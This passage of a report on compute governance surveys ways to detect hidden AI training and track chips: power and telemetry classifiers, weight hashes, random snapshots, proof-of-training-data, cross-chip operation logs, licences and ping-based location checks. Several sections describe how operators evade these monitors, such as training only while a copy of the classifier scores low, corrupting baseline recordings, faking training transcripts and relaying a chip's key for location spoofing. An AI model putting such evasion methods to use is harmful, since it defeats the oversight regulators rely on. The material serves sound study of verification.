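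Petrie and Aarne would address this by tracking the data that enters a group of chips, since each part of a divided job needs results from the others. The operator would have to show that an auditor had inspected the data, or else wait before using it. Small amounts could enter without inspection or delay, but the device would log them so that they couldn't add up unnoticed. If each job may use 10²⁶ operations and new data must wait three months, a run of 10²⁷ operations would need ten jobs with nine waits between them, or at least 27 months. (Petrie and Aarne count ten waits and get 30.) For parts that run at the same time, a delay of a few seconds might be enough, because the chips in a training run exchange data constantly.

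This is a good defence against smuggling in a partly trained model, which takes up many gigabytes. The training text for the large run would also be hard to hide, because 15 trillion tokens take up about 32 terabytes even at 17 bits each. But an interpreter's table can be tiny. The five rows that train the toy model contain only 20 numbers, so a rule that allowed small amounts of data would allow them too.

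### The three clauses for M

If one of the kernels on record for M is an interpreter, the first clause, which compares hashes, still holds but no longer determines what the chips compute. The authority could repair the clause by including the launches, their arguments and any tables in the hash, and by refusing to approve kernels that accept tables from users.

The second clause, that no launch writes to W, also holds if the interpreter has a proof like the one for the toy kernel. But the clause loses most of its value, because the interpreter could train a copy of the weights in its own memory.

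The third clause, the budget of N operations, is the hardest to evade, provided the count includes every kind of arithmetic. A counter that recorded only floating-point operations would miss an emulator that did the same calculations with integers. Even an accurate count only limits retraining. Training takes three times as many operations per token as inference, so a budget that lets M process 300 million tokens would also be enough to train a copy of M on 100 million.

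## Detecting disallowed training and weight updates

An operation budget can't stop an operator from training a copy of the approved model, M, so a regulator who wants to ban training but allow inference has to find out which one a chip is doing.

### How training differs from inference

During inference, a chip makes only forward passes, running the input through the network's layers to get an output. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight contributed to the error, and an optimizer update, which changes the weights. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found that the update distinguishes training from inference most clearly. The GPU's power use dips briefly during the update, probably because the update's speed depends on memory rather than arithmetic.

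Training on many chips also makes their power use rise and fall in a regular cycle. The chips use more power while they calculate and less while they exchange gradients, the adjustments each chip has worked out for the weights. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, put the rate at about one cycle a second. In their model of a data centre, inference has no such cycle because requests constantly join and leave the batch being processed.

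Some kinds of training are much harder to tell from inference. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights. For an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, these might be two matrices, 8,192 by 16 and 16 by 8,192, which together have 1/256 as many weights, so the update is very small.

Reinforcement learning alternates between inference and training. The model writes many answers, and a training step then makes the better ones more likely. If a model learns from its users at run time, the chips that serve customers are also training it. A chip can also contribute to training without making a backward pass, when the model it runs writes text that developers later use to train another model. Measurements of the chip can't distinguish that text from a chatbot's replies, so enforcing a rule about it requires tracking where the text goes.

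### Locked weights and random hashes

Under the rule for M, no launch may write to W, the memory that holds M's weights. The chip could enforce this by making W read-only once the weights are loaded. It would then refuse writes to W from any kernel, so nobody would have to prove anything about individual kernels. The driver must not be able to unlock W, because the operator controls the driver.

The chip could also check for changes by hashing W and comparing the result with the hash on record for M. The 70-billion-parameter model's weights take up 141 gigabytes and would nearly fill the memory of two H100s. At 3,000 gigabytes a second, each H100 could read its half in about 24 milliseconds. Shavit (2023) says in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that hashing has little overhead if the firmware can use the chip's own computing power.

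Shavit wants such checks at random times, because an operator who knew the schedule could restore the correct weights just before each one. The firmware must also be able to locate the weights. Otherwise, an operator could leave an unaltered copy of M at the expected address and run an altered copy stored elsewhere in memory. Shavit also suggests logging the compiled code, so that an inspector can later work out which memory the kernels treated as weights.

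If the firmware is sound, a matching hash proves that W holds M's weights. The hash doesn't cover the rest of the memory, where an operator could train a copy of M or a set of LoRA add-ons. A chatbot needs some writable memory for each conversation, but the chip could erase it when the conversation ends so that nothing learned from one user carries over to the next.

### Classifying workloads from their physical traces

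In 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up gaming GPUs, NVIDIA released cards that detected the Ethereum mining calculation and roughly halved its speed. Shavit cites these limits as a precedent for enforcing rules through firmware. Miners eventually defeated the limiter. They could tell from the mining speed whether a trick had worked, and there was no penalty for a failed attempt.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests a classifier that uses nine readings NVIDIA's GPUs already report, including power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. It identified training with 98.2% accuracy across nine GPU models. The researchers then spent five rounds devising ways to disguise training and retraining the classifier to catch them. In the last round, they designed the disguises with access to the classifier itself. One disguise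 was to run a copy of the classifier and train only while the copy put the probability of training below 30%. Disguises like this fooled the existing classifier up to 94% of the time. After the researchers retrained it on some of these disguises, it caught 43–87% of the training hidden by the others.

Training on several GPUs was much harder to hide. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of it, partly by recognising the traffic between chips as they combined their results. This is reassuring because the largest training runs need thousands of chips, although these tests used at most eight.

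More detailed readings may not be practical. Rahman and Tajdari describe WAVE, a system that uses 24 performance counters for each kernel and identifies families of inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy. Collecting the counters adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours.

Readings from the chip pass through software that the operator controls, so the operator could replay old readings from a permitted job. Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this by clamping a current probe around the power cables of an H200 GPU. From five-second recordings, they separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which cut its speed by 28–69%. A classifier trained without examples of the disguise being tested still detected at least 99% of the training under three of them. Under the fourth, which scattered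 LoRA updates among ordinary inference, it detected 48–88%, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the power dip of the optimizer update raised this to at least 98%.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same type of probe. The operator declares the permitted work, the inspector records it, and the detector flags anything that looks different, without having been taught what training looks like. The detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds. The test used one GPU and a model with 168 million weights.

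This method depends on recordings of permitted work, which an operator could corrupt by training while the inspector recorded. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 5% of 340 recorded five-second windows scored above it. Adding 18 windows of training, about 5% of the new total, raised the threshold to the level of the training scores. The detector then missed all the training in the hardest case, where training and inference ran side by side, and raised no extra alarms on permitted work that might have warned the inspector.

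A meter for a whole data centre would be easier to install. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated one that needs only two readings a second and follows the rhythm of training as it drifts. It caught at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes. Of the eight disguises they tried, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step was effective. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the meter still caught at least 87% of these runs over a full day. In small experiments, varying the work this much required 93–267% more computing to train an equally good model. Nobody has tested the meter in a real data centre, and other work with a similar rhythm would also set it off.

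### Shavit's weight snapshots

Shavit's full scheme uses random hashes to investigate models that nobody has approved in advance. It has four steps:

1. At random moments, on average once every ten days, signed firmware pauses the chip and copies the model weights in its memory to the developer's storage. The firmware keeps a hash of the copy, so the developer can't alter it unnoticed.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data in order, the settings and the weights saved along the way.
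3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a register of owners, read their hashes and look for signs of tampering.
4. For each hash, the developer supplies the matching transcript on a small, isolated cluster that both sides trust. The inspectors check that training as described would have produced the weights with that hash.

The third step is affordable because a large run uses many chips and the inspectors need to find only one of them. Take a limit of 10²⁵ operations and a developer with 100,000 H100s, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second:

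- Spread over a year, 10²⁵ operations need at least 317 chips, or 0.317% of the total.
- The chance that a chip has taken at least one snapshot in a 30-day inspection period is 1 − e^(−0.1 × 30), or 95%.
- A randomly chosen chip therefore has a 0.317% × 0.95 = 0.301% chance of exposing the run.
- The chance that n inspections all miss it is (1 − 0.00301)ⁿ, which falls to 10% when n is 763.

Inspecting 763 chips a year, or about 63 every 30 days, would give a 90% chance of catching the run. Spreading the run over more time would use fewer chips but give inspectors more chances to catch it. Shavit calculates that this barely helps the developer. A snapshot from before the run passes the limit isn't incriminating, because the developer might have stopped there. The 90% chance therefore applies only to runs of at least 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

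Catching smaller runs takes many more inspections. To catch a run the size of GPT-3, which took 3.14 × 10²³ operations, inspectors would need to examine about 24,300 of the 100,000 chips a year. Shavit estimated that enforcing a limit of about 10²⁵ operations across a world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. The number of inspections grows in proportion to the stock of chips.

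The firmware still can't easily distinguish training a model from other work, such as simulating the climate. Shavit would exempt some chips until there is a reliable way to do so, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that the developer allowed inspectors to monitor.

### Proof-of-learning and its critics

The re-execution in Shavit's fourth step comes from *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021), which proposed a way for developers to prove that they had trained a model themselves. The developer saves checkpoints of the weights at regular intervals and logs the data and settings. A verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them and compares the resulting weights with the logged ones. Because hardware introduces small random differences, the verifier has to accept any result that is close enough.

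*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that several different checkpoints may fall within this tolerance. Later attacks showed how to fake a whole transcript, either by choosing "random" starting weights that are already close to the finished ones or by constructing training examples whose gradients point towards them. The original scheme was meant to resist only cheaters who used less computing than the real training took, and a state hiding a forbidden model might be willing to use more.

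Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, define a stricter standard called proof-of-training-data. The verifier must, with high probability, accept an honest transcript and reject any false one that a cheater could feasibly construct. To block the known attacks, they require the developer to generate the starting weights from a known random process and fix the data order before training.

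A verifier that repeats only a few training segments can easily miss a fake. Suppose a developer faked 100 of the 1,000 segments in a transcript, and the verifier repeats ten chosen at random. The chance that all ten are genuine is about 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Choi and colleagues therefore added a test that takes less computation and covers every segment. They found that a model does unusually well on text it has just trained on, and that this advantage fades as training continues. If the developer skipped part of the declared data, the model won't show this advantage on that part.

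The test can also give an upper limit on the share of declared training data that the developer skipped. The verifier measures how much the model improved on each of a set of texts it never trained on, and finds the level below which the lowest 10% fall. If 4% of the declared training texts fall below that level, the developer skipped at most 4 ÷ 10, or 40%, of them. If 1% do, the limit is 10%.

These tools can add as little as 1.3% to the computing used for the original training, but Choi and colleagues say they are "not provably robust", so they provide strong evidence rather than proof. They will almost certainly miss a change to only a few examples, which is a problem if the rule bans a few particularly dangerous documents. Shavit notes that developers can't specify the data in advance for some kinds of reinforcement learning, because the model generates it during training. Even a perfect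 transcript describes only the run that the developer declared, so finding undeclared runs requires another method, such as random snapshots.

### Checking that an answer came from M

Baker and colleagues similarly divide the problem into checking that declared work was done as claimed and checking that chips did no undeclared work. For a chatbot, the first check means verifying that a given answer came from M. Cryptographic systems such as FlashProve can prove this, but doing so takes far more computing than generating the answer.

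A verifier with M's weights can instead recompute the answer from the same prompt and random seed. This takes less work than generating the answer, because the verifier already has the whole text and can process all its tokens at once, as a chip does with a prompt. But different chips may round differently, which occasionally changes the chosen word, so the verifier has to allow small differences or make the calculation exactly repeatable. If the verifier allows too much difference, it may also accept answers from M with a slight LoRA modification. A match within a tolerance is therefore only statistical evidence that the unmodified M produced the answer.

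Checks like these help detect training by showing how much of a chip's capacity the declared work used. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden work would be possible if the verifier knew the declared work and the total energy used. The operator can run the declared work more efficiently than expected and use the saved energy for hidden work, or switch to a faster number format. An A100 GPU does 8-bit operations twice as fast as the 16-bit ones common in AI, so if the declared 16-bit work takes half the time, the chip can do as many 8-bit operations in the other half as it could have done 16-bit operations in the whole period.

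Measurements on A100s showed that a power meter couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity in the declared format. If the verifier could also repeat the declared work under the same conditions and impose other restrictions, the undetectable amount fell to 0.059 times capacity. That may be good enough for a limit on large runs, but it is very weak against retraining. On the installation of 8,960 TPUs, which does 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, 5.9% of capacity could retrain the 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens in under four minutes.

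The calculation also assumes that the declared work ran. Kimpson, Baker and Graham warn that an operator can satisfy some zero-knowledge proofs of inference using little compute by running a "hollow" model, which would leave more capacity for hidden work.

### Counting operations across many chips

A limit on training needs a total for the whole job, and a simple running total goes wrong when chips pass data back and forth. Petrie and Aarne solve this with the interlocks that sit on each accelerator's data path. Each interlock keeps a log with a separate count for every chip whose work could have influenced its data:

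1. The operator switches the accelerator off and on again to clear its memory. The interlock gives itself a new session number and starts its own count at zero.
2. As the accelerator works, the interlock adds the operations to that count.
3. When the accelerator sends data, the interlock first sends its entire log.
4. The receiving interlock adds any new chips to its own log. For chips already listed, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

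Keeping the higher count works because a chip's count only ever rises, so the higher of two counts must be the more recent. In Petrie and Aarne's example, chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back:

| Event | Log at A | Log at B | With one running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A does 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | Empty | A has 2,000 |
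| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000 | B has 2,000 |
| B does 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | B has 3,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A has 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 |

The single total counts A's first 2,000 operations twice. The logs add up to 3,000, which is correct.

Each entry needs 16 bytes for the session number and 12 for the count, so a log covering a million chips is roughly 30 megabytes. An H100 could send that to a neighbouring GPU in about 0.03 milliseconds. The log is negligible beside the gigabytes that chips usually exchange, but sending it would slow down a job that sends many tiny messages. Petrie and Aarne suggest that some chips could combine the counts of a whole group.

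During a long transmission, the accelerator can keep working after the log has been sent and use the results in the rest of the message. To limit this, the interlock adds an allowance to the count it sends and stops the transmission if the accelerator exceeds that allowance. It also holds back incoming data until the transmission ends.

Data from outside the group still has to be inspected or held, perhaps for three months, and the interlock also logs its hash. Finished weights leave with a signed copy of the full log, so anyone who later combines them with other results can avoid counting the same work twice.

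If the interlocks are secure and each counts its own chip's work correctly, the total is an upper limit on the operations behind a result. It may exceed the true number because it includes everything each chip has done since it was switched on, even unrelated work. Counting a chip's operations is the weak point. Petrie and Aarne list performance counters, kernel analysis and power use as ways to do this, but power use is a poor guide to the number of operations.

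The log also leaves out work that never reaches the result. If a model writes a thousand solutions to a problem and the developer trains another model on the best one, the log may not count the operations spent on the other 999. It doesn't add up the work of chips that serve different users and exchange no data, either. The log can therefore be used to enforce a limit on training one model, but not the total budget, N, for all uses of M.

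### False alarms and misses

The methods make different mistakes and offer different degrees of certainty:

| Method | False alarms | Training it misses | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of M's weights | None without a fault | Training outside W | Proof, if the firmware is sound |
| Readings from the GPU (Rahman and Tajdari) | 3.06% of other work | 1.1% undisguised, 13–57% under the hardest disguises | Probability measured in tests |
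| Comparison with declared work (Kimpson) | One in 8.8 hours | None of 188 episodes | Probability measured in tests |
| Simulated data-centre meter (Kimpson, Baker and Graham) | 1% of observations | Up to 4% undisguised, 73% under the hardest disguise | Probability estimated by simulation |
| Random snapshots (Shavit) | Honest runs with lost or incomplete transcripts | 10% of runs at twice the limit | Probability set by the number of inspections |
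| Operation logs (Petrie and Aarne) | Unrelated work in the same session | Discarded work | Proof, if interlocks and local counts are sound |

The probabilities measured in tests hold only for disguises like the ones the researchers tried, and a determined operator will look for others. Shavit's 90% figure doesn't depend on guessing the operator's methods, because nobody can predict which chips the inspectors will choose. But it assumes that the snapshots are genuine and that the inspectors can recognise a false transcript, and nobody has yet proved a method for recognising one.

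False alarms matter more when violations are rare. If one in 10,000 of the periods that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier examines contained forbidden training, it would catch nearly all of these but also flag about 306 of every 10,000 innocent periods. Only about one alarm in 310 would be genuine. Kimpson's GPU produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a group of 16,000 GPUs would give inspectors about 1,800 false alarms an hour. The rate is very uncertain because it rests on a single alarm and the GPU was idle for most of the 8.8 hours.

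Even a correct alarm from Kimpson's detector shows only that the GPU did undeclared work. The detector also flags unrelated scientific computing and training runs that throw away every update. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation but may have an innocent explanation. Inspectors could use such alarms to decide which chips to examine first, then use those chips' snapshots and logs to establish what happened.

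## Offline licences, usage metering and location checks

Inspectors can examine a chip only if they can find it. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had taken between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s' worth of computing power to China by the end of 2025, in violation of US export controls. Its median estimate is 660,000, or about 3% of the world's stock.

Four mechanisms could help regulators control chips without examining workloads. An offline licence lets a chip work for a limited time, and a meter records how much the chip has computed. A limit on links between chips restricts how many can work together, and a location check shows roughly where a chip is. All four are simpler than proof-gating, and one company already offers a form of location check.

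### Permission that runs out

An offline licence is a signed message that lets one chip work until a certain date or for a certain number of operations. The operator can carry it to the chip on a memory stick, so it works even in data centres with no internet connection. Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) propose offline licences in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. Aarne, Fist and Withers (2024) make a similar proposal in *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the think tank CNAS.

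Suppose an authority wants to let chip number 4417 work for another 30 days:

1. The authority writes a message containing the chip's number, a serial number and the allowance, and signs it.
2. The chip checks the signature against the authority's public key and confirms that the message contains its own number. A copy of the licence is therefore useless on any other chip.
3. The chip confirms that the serial number is higher than the last one it accepted, then records the new one in memory that keeps its contents without power. Otherwise, the operator could load the same licence every month.
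4. The chip reduces the allowance as it works. When nothing is left, it starts no more kernels until it receives a new licence.

The chip can measure the allowance with a clock or a counter. A clock has to keep running while the chip is unplugged, so it needs a battery, and an attacker may try to stop it. A counter changes only when the chip is computing, so unused permission never expires. An operator could store a licensed chip for a year and still use the whole allowance.

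Anyone who steals a licensed chip also gets the rest of its allowance. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, 10,000 stolen H100s with 60 days left could perform 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations, five times the European Union's threshold. With a week left, they could perform 6 × 10²⁴. Shorter licences leave thieves less to use, but the authority has to issue more of them. A computer could easily sign millions a week. Deciding who should get them is harder, because the authority has to find out who has each chip and how they use it.

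Some existing chips might be able to enforce licences. In 2024 James Petrie, one of the flexHEG developers, designed a licensing scheme that needs only a firmware update, provided the chip checks firmware signatures, rejects outdated firmware and has some protected memory. Public documents suggested that the H100 has all three. An attacker with physical access might still defeat the check, though it would be difficult to do this reliably on thousands of chips.

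Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, wants US law to require something similar. In 2025 he told Reuters that he planned a bill to stop chips from starting up without a proper licence. He now intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Somebody would verify the licence before the chip could connect, so the check might be online.

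### Counting a chip's work

A licence for a fixed number of operations needs a meter, as does the budget of N operations for the approved model, M. The simplest meter measures how long the chip has been working and assumes that it ran at full speed. It would count 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations for 1,000 H100s running for 30 days. If the chips averaged 40% of full speed, they would have performed only about 1.0 × 10²⁴. This meter never undercounts, which suits a regulator, but an honest operator running at that speed would run out of budget after 40% of the permitted work.

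Counting the operations themselves is fairer, but the meter has to allow for different number formats. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 1,980 trillion 8-bit ones, so a plain count would use up the budget twice as fast in the 8-bit format. A meter could correct for this by weighting each operation by the number of bits in its format. US export rules do the same when they rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number. The H100 scores 15,840 in both formats (990 × 16 and 1,980 × 8).

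A meter reading shows how busy a company's chips are, which competitors might want to know. If each chip enforces its own usage budget, the reading never has to leave the chip. But one chip's meter doesn't cover the other chips working on the same job, so limiting a whole training run would need something like Petrie and Aarne's logs of operations across chips. A meter also gives the same reading for serving a model as for an equal amount of training.

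### Limiting which chips work together

Large training runs need thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, while a chatbot can run on a few. Kulp and colleagues therefore also propose letting a chip communicate at high speed only with a fixed set of other chips. Encryption could enforce this, as in O'Gara and colleagues' proposal. Each chip would hold the public keys of the other chips in its set and establish encryption keys only with them. A slow link would carry all other data, including users' questions and the replies.

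Suppose two groups of chips train copies of the 70-billion-parameter model on different data. After each step, each group sends the other its adjustments to the weights, which take up 141 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. An NVLink connection at 900 gigabytes a second would carry them in 0.16 seconds, but a link limited to one gigabyte a second would take 141 seconds. If the calculation for each step takes one second, the slow link makes training more than 100 times slower. The slow link would hardly affect a chatbot, because the whole model fits on two H100s and a reply is only a few kilobytes of text.

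Developers can avoid much of this delay by exchanging data less often. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, has each group of chips train alone for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their results. With one exchange every 500 steps, the slow link would add only 28% to training time.

Some AI developers have already worked with slower links. After the United States restricted chip exports in 2022, NVIDIA sold Chinese customers the H800, a version of the H100 with its NVLink speed cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. This shows that developers will redesign their software to suit the links they have, but it is weak evidence about a strict limit, because the H800's limit was much milder than one gigabyte a second and didn't restrict which chips could work together.

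### Measuring distance with a timer

GPS seems the obvious way to locate a chip, but its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre, and they are easy to fake. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes an alternative that times a message to the chip and back:

1. A landmark server, whose location is known, sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
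2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the timer when the reply arrives, and confirms that the signature belongs to the right chip.

Nothing travels faster than light, so the time limits the distance:

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to reach the chip and return, the chip is at most 300,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,500 kilometres away. Light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so the limit is about 1,000 kilometres if the signal went through fibre. A cautious regulator would use 1,500, because radio signals travel through air almost as fast as light in a vacuum.

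Suppose a company has permission to keep a chip in Singapore. Shenzhen, in China, is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a chip there would need at least 17 milliseconds to reply to a landmark in Singapore. A reply in 10 milliseconds therefore proves that the chip isn't in Shenzhen, although it could be in Bangkok or Jakarta. If the reply takes one millisecond, the chip is within 150 kilometres of the landmark.

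An operator can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner, so delaying it only makes the chip seem farther away. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away or that the operator delayed it, because a busy network or an indirect route has the same effect. If the chip takes a millisecond to sign its reply, its maximum possible distance grows by 150 kilometres, and the regulator can subtract this only if nobody could make the chip sign faster.

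The private key is the weak point, because a smuggler who extracted it from a chip could put it on a server in Singapore, which would answer every message while the chip worked in China. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes recognising each GPU by its hardware instead of by a stored key. The method re-identified up to 100% of GPUs in small tests, but it still has to be shown to work on many more chips and against people trying to fool it.

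Cost estimates for location checks depend on what they include. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal, considers a software-only version feasible and relatively cheap. Related research cited by Transformer suggests that rolling out the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* also expects an update to be enough, because the chips already have the communication hardware. A working system would also need landmark servers, a record of where each chip should be and people to investigate suspicious results.

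### CSET's assessment

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), assesses each tracking method by its accuracy, security and repeatability, and by whether regulators could verify its results. It rates timed messages (which it calls ping-based location verification) and physical inspections as the most feasible. It also finds timed messages more robust than other ways of locating a chip remotely, software for tracking inventory, video inspections and inspections by post.

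CSET favours a central system of timed messages, with inspectors following up suspicious results. Its companion cost comparison finds timed messages more cost-effective than inspections and suggests that a small number of inspections would be enough. CSET calls the cost of location checks feasible but "non-trivial", and thinks the checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. But it also argues that they have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention.

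According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET says location checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. That is too imprecise to reliably distinguish a data centre in Singapore from one across the strait in Johor Bahru, Malaysia. The checks also can't show who is using a chip, so they miss a Chinese company that rents chips in Singapore over the internet.

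CSET suggests first letting companies choose and test their own methods, after which the US export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), could require whichever worked best. It also advises that one organisation should know where every chip is supposed to be, even after several changes of owner, and that an independent body certified by BIS should run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

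### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, introduced in 2025, is the main location tool in commercial use. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and will be mandatory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States. The announcement doesn't give a start date, and Voltgrid News notes that NVIDIA hasn't named the chips concerned or explained what will happen to operators who decline.

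Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool infers a GPU's location from server readings and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes it as a free, open-source service that shows customers where their GPUs are, monitors the GPUs' health and uses cryptography to check their integrity. Its signed reports reportedly work only on the Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin generations, so they would not help find a smuggled H100.

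The requirement would deter neoclouds from selling chips to smugglers, because they would have to explain why the chips had stopped reporting. As announced, though, it doesn't cover a company that buys GPUs for its own use. NVIDIA both runs the service and profits from selling the chips, which is the kind of conflict of interest CSET wants to avoid. Some buyers may still welcome the tool. An executive at one NVIDIA reseller told Martin that his company would gladly adopt it if that helped customers in Malaysia get approval for GPUs.

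### The remote-access rule

A new US rule on rented chips took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says it should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing export restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that were already doing this have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for US companies.

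"Significant" means a TPP of more than 12 million in one data centre or across several linked ones. An H100 has a TPP of 15,840, so the threshold is about 758 H100s. If each chip ran 10¹⁵ operations a second, they would take about five months to reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Chinese companies can therefore still rent a lot of computing power without a licence, though not enough to train a leading model quickly. It may also be hard to prove that several data centres are linked, though this would be easier if chips could communicate only with listed partners.

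A licence under this rule is a legal document that the chip doesn't check. If a data centre breaks the rule, its GPUs keep working until somebody finds out.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, would require chipmakers to provide a way to verify that exported chips haven't gone to forbidden destinations. The draft allows inspections of the buyer's premises, statements from companies or timed messages from the chips, according to Newsroom America. The US Secretary of Commerce would decide which were acceptable.

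Like the remote-access rule, the bill would leave the chips running. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause that bars anyone from interpreting the bill as requiring a kill switch or any other mechanism that hinders a chip.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, finds some weaknesses in the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026, though she says she has no legal training. Inspections need only be "periodic", so an operator who knew the schedule could move chips back before the inspectors arrived. The Commerce Department would have a year to require the first mechanisms, compared with 180 days in the original bill. It would have two years from enactment to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them. If the bill became law in December 2026, stronger mechanisms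 might not be compulsory until the end of 2030.

The committee's version would also require companies to tell BIS if, after a reasonable time for repairs, a check still fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. If the checks use timed messages, slow networks could lead to many reports about honest customers, and BIS would need enough staff to investigate them.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China* reports that industry lobbyists also say the bill would hold back American chipmakers. Six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology, and might gain business from the bill, replied that it would make American chipmakers more competitive.

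Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, told *MIT Technology Review* in November that NVIDIA's staff had been much more positive in private. Newsroom America relays his account that they reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this" but never put anything in writing. NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment. Its decision later that month to require Fleet Intelligence makes his account more believable, but timing messages to a chip is harder when its owner is trying to deceive the regulator.

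The bill is now close to becoming law. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move in July to add three export-control bills, including this one, to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee chair and the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to this on 3 December. Congressional leaders expected to release the text within days, and its details may differ from the committee's version.

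### Making renewal depend on evidence

Licences would make the other three mechanisms more effective, because an authority could renew a licence only after receiving evidence of compliance. Suppose M's operator has 1,000 H100s with 30-day licences. Before each renewal, every chip would report three things in a signed message:

- its meter reading;
- the result of a recent location check;
- the chips it has exchanged data with.

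Chips smuggled to China would fail the location check and stop working within 30 days, even if nobody found them. Today a failed check only gives investigators a lead. Baker and colleagues' compliance-locked chips work the same way, except that the check uses a record of what each chip has computed instead of its location.

The licence period limits how much damage an operator can do by cheating. In 30 days, the 1,000 H100s could perform at most 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of the European threshold. But they could retrain the 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens in under a minute. Preventing this would require a check before each launch, such as a proof that covers the kernels and their order.

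If each licence also contained the hash of the current specification, a proof-gated chip's rules would expire with the licence. Aarne and Petrie suggest similar expiring rules for flexHEG devices.

### The four mechanisms beside proof-gating

IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* distinguishes between checking where a chip is, who uses it and what they use it for. Fleet Intelligence helps check location, and the remote-access rule deals with who uses the chip. None of the tools now used to enforce export controls inspects what a workload does. Fleet Intelligence collects GPU readings similar to those Rahman and Tajdari's classifier used to recognise training, but NVIDIA presents the tool only as a check on location, health and integrity.

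| Mechanism | Evidence used | What it cannot see | Secrets exposed | Hardware needed | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licence | Signed permission for one chip | The workload, the user and the location | Who has the chip | Signature check, protected memory, and a counter or clock | Designed on paper; might need only new firmware |
| Meter | Count of operations or working time | The purpose of the work, and work on other chips | How busy the chips are, if readings leave them | A counter that the owner can't reset | Chips have ordinary counters; secure totals are only designs |
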